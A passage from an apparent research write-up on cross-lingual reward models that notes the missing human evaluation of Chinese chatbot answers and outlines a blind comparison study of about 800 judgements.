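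Wen and colleagues don't give the individual win rates, so their study doesn't show how much any of these reward models improves Chinese answers. A correlation can be high whether the best model beats the baseline 55% of the time or 80%.

### The missing test with Chinese readers

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained a Chinese chatbot with an English-trained reward model and then had Chinese readers judge its answers. *CroCo* comes close, but its chatbots wrote only in European languages.

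Most of the materials for such a study already exist. Researchers could repeat the DPO experiment by Hong and colleagues with Chinese prompts. They could also add a version of the chatbot trained on labels from a reward model that learned from native Chinese judgements. Readers who did not help label that data would then compare the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

A study with about 800 comparisons would detect a 55-45 preference between two chatbots four times out of five. One person working at the pace of the CheemsBench annotators would need roughly 20 working days to make that many comparisons.
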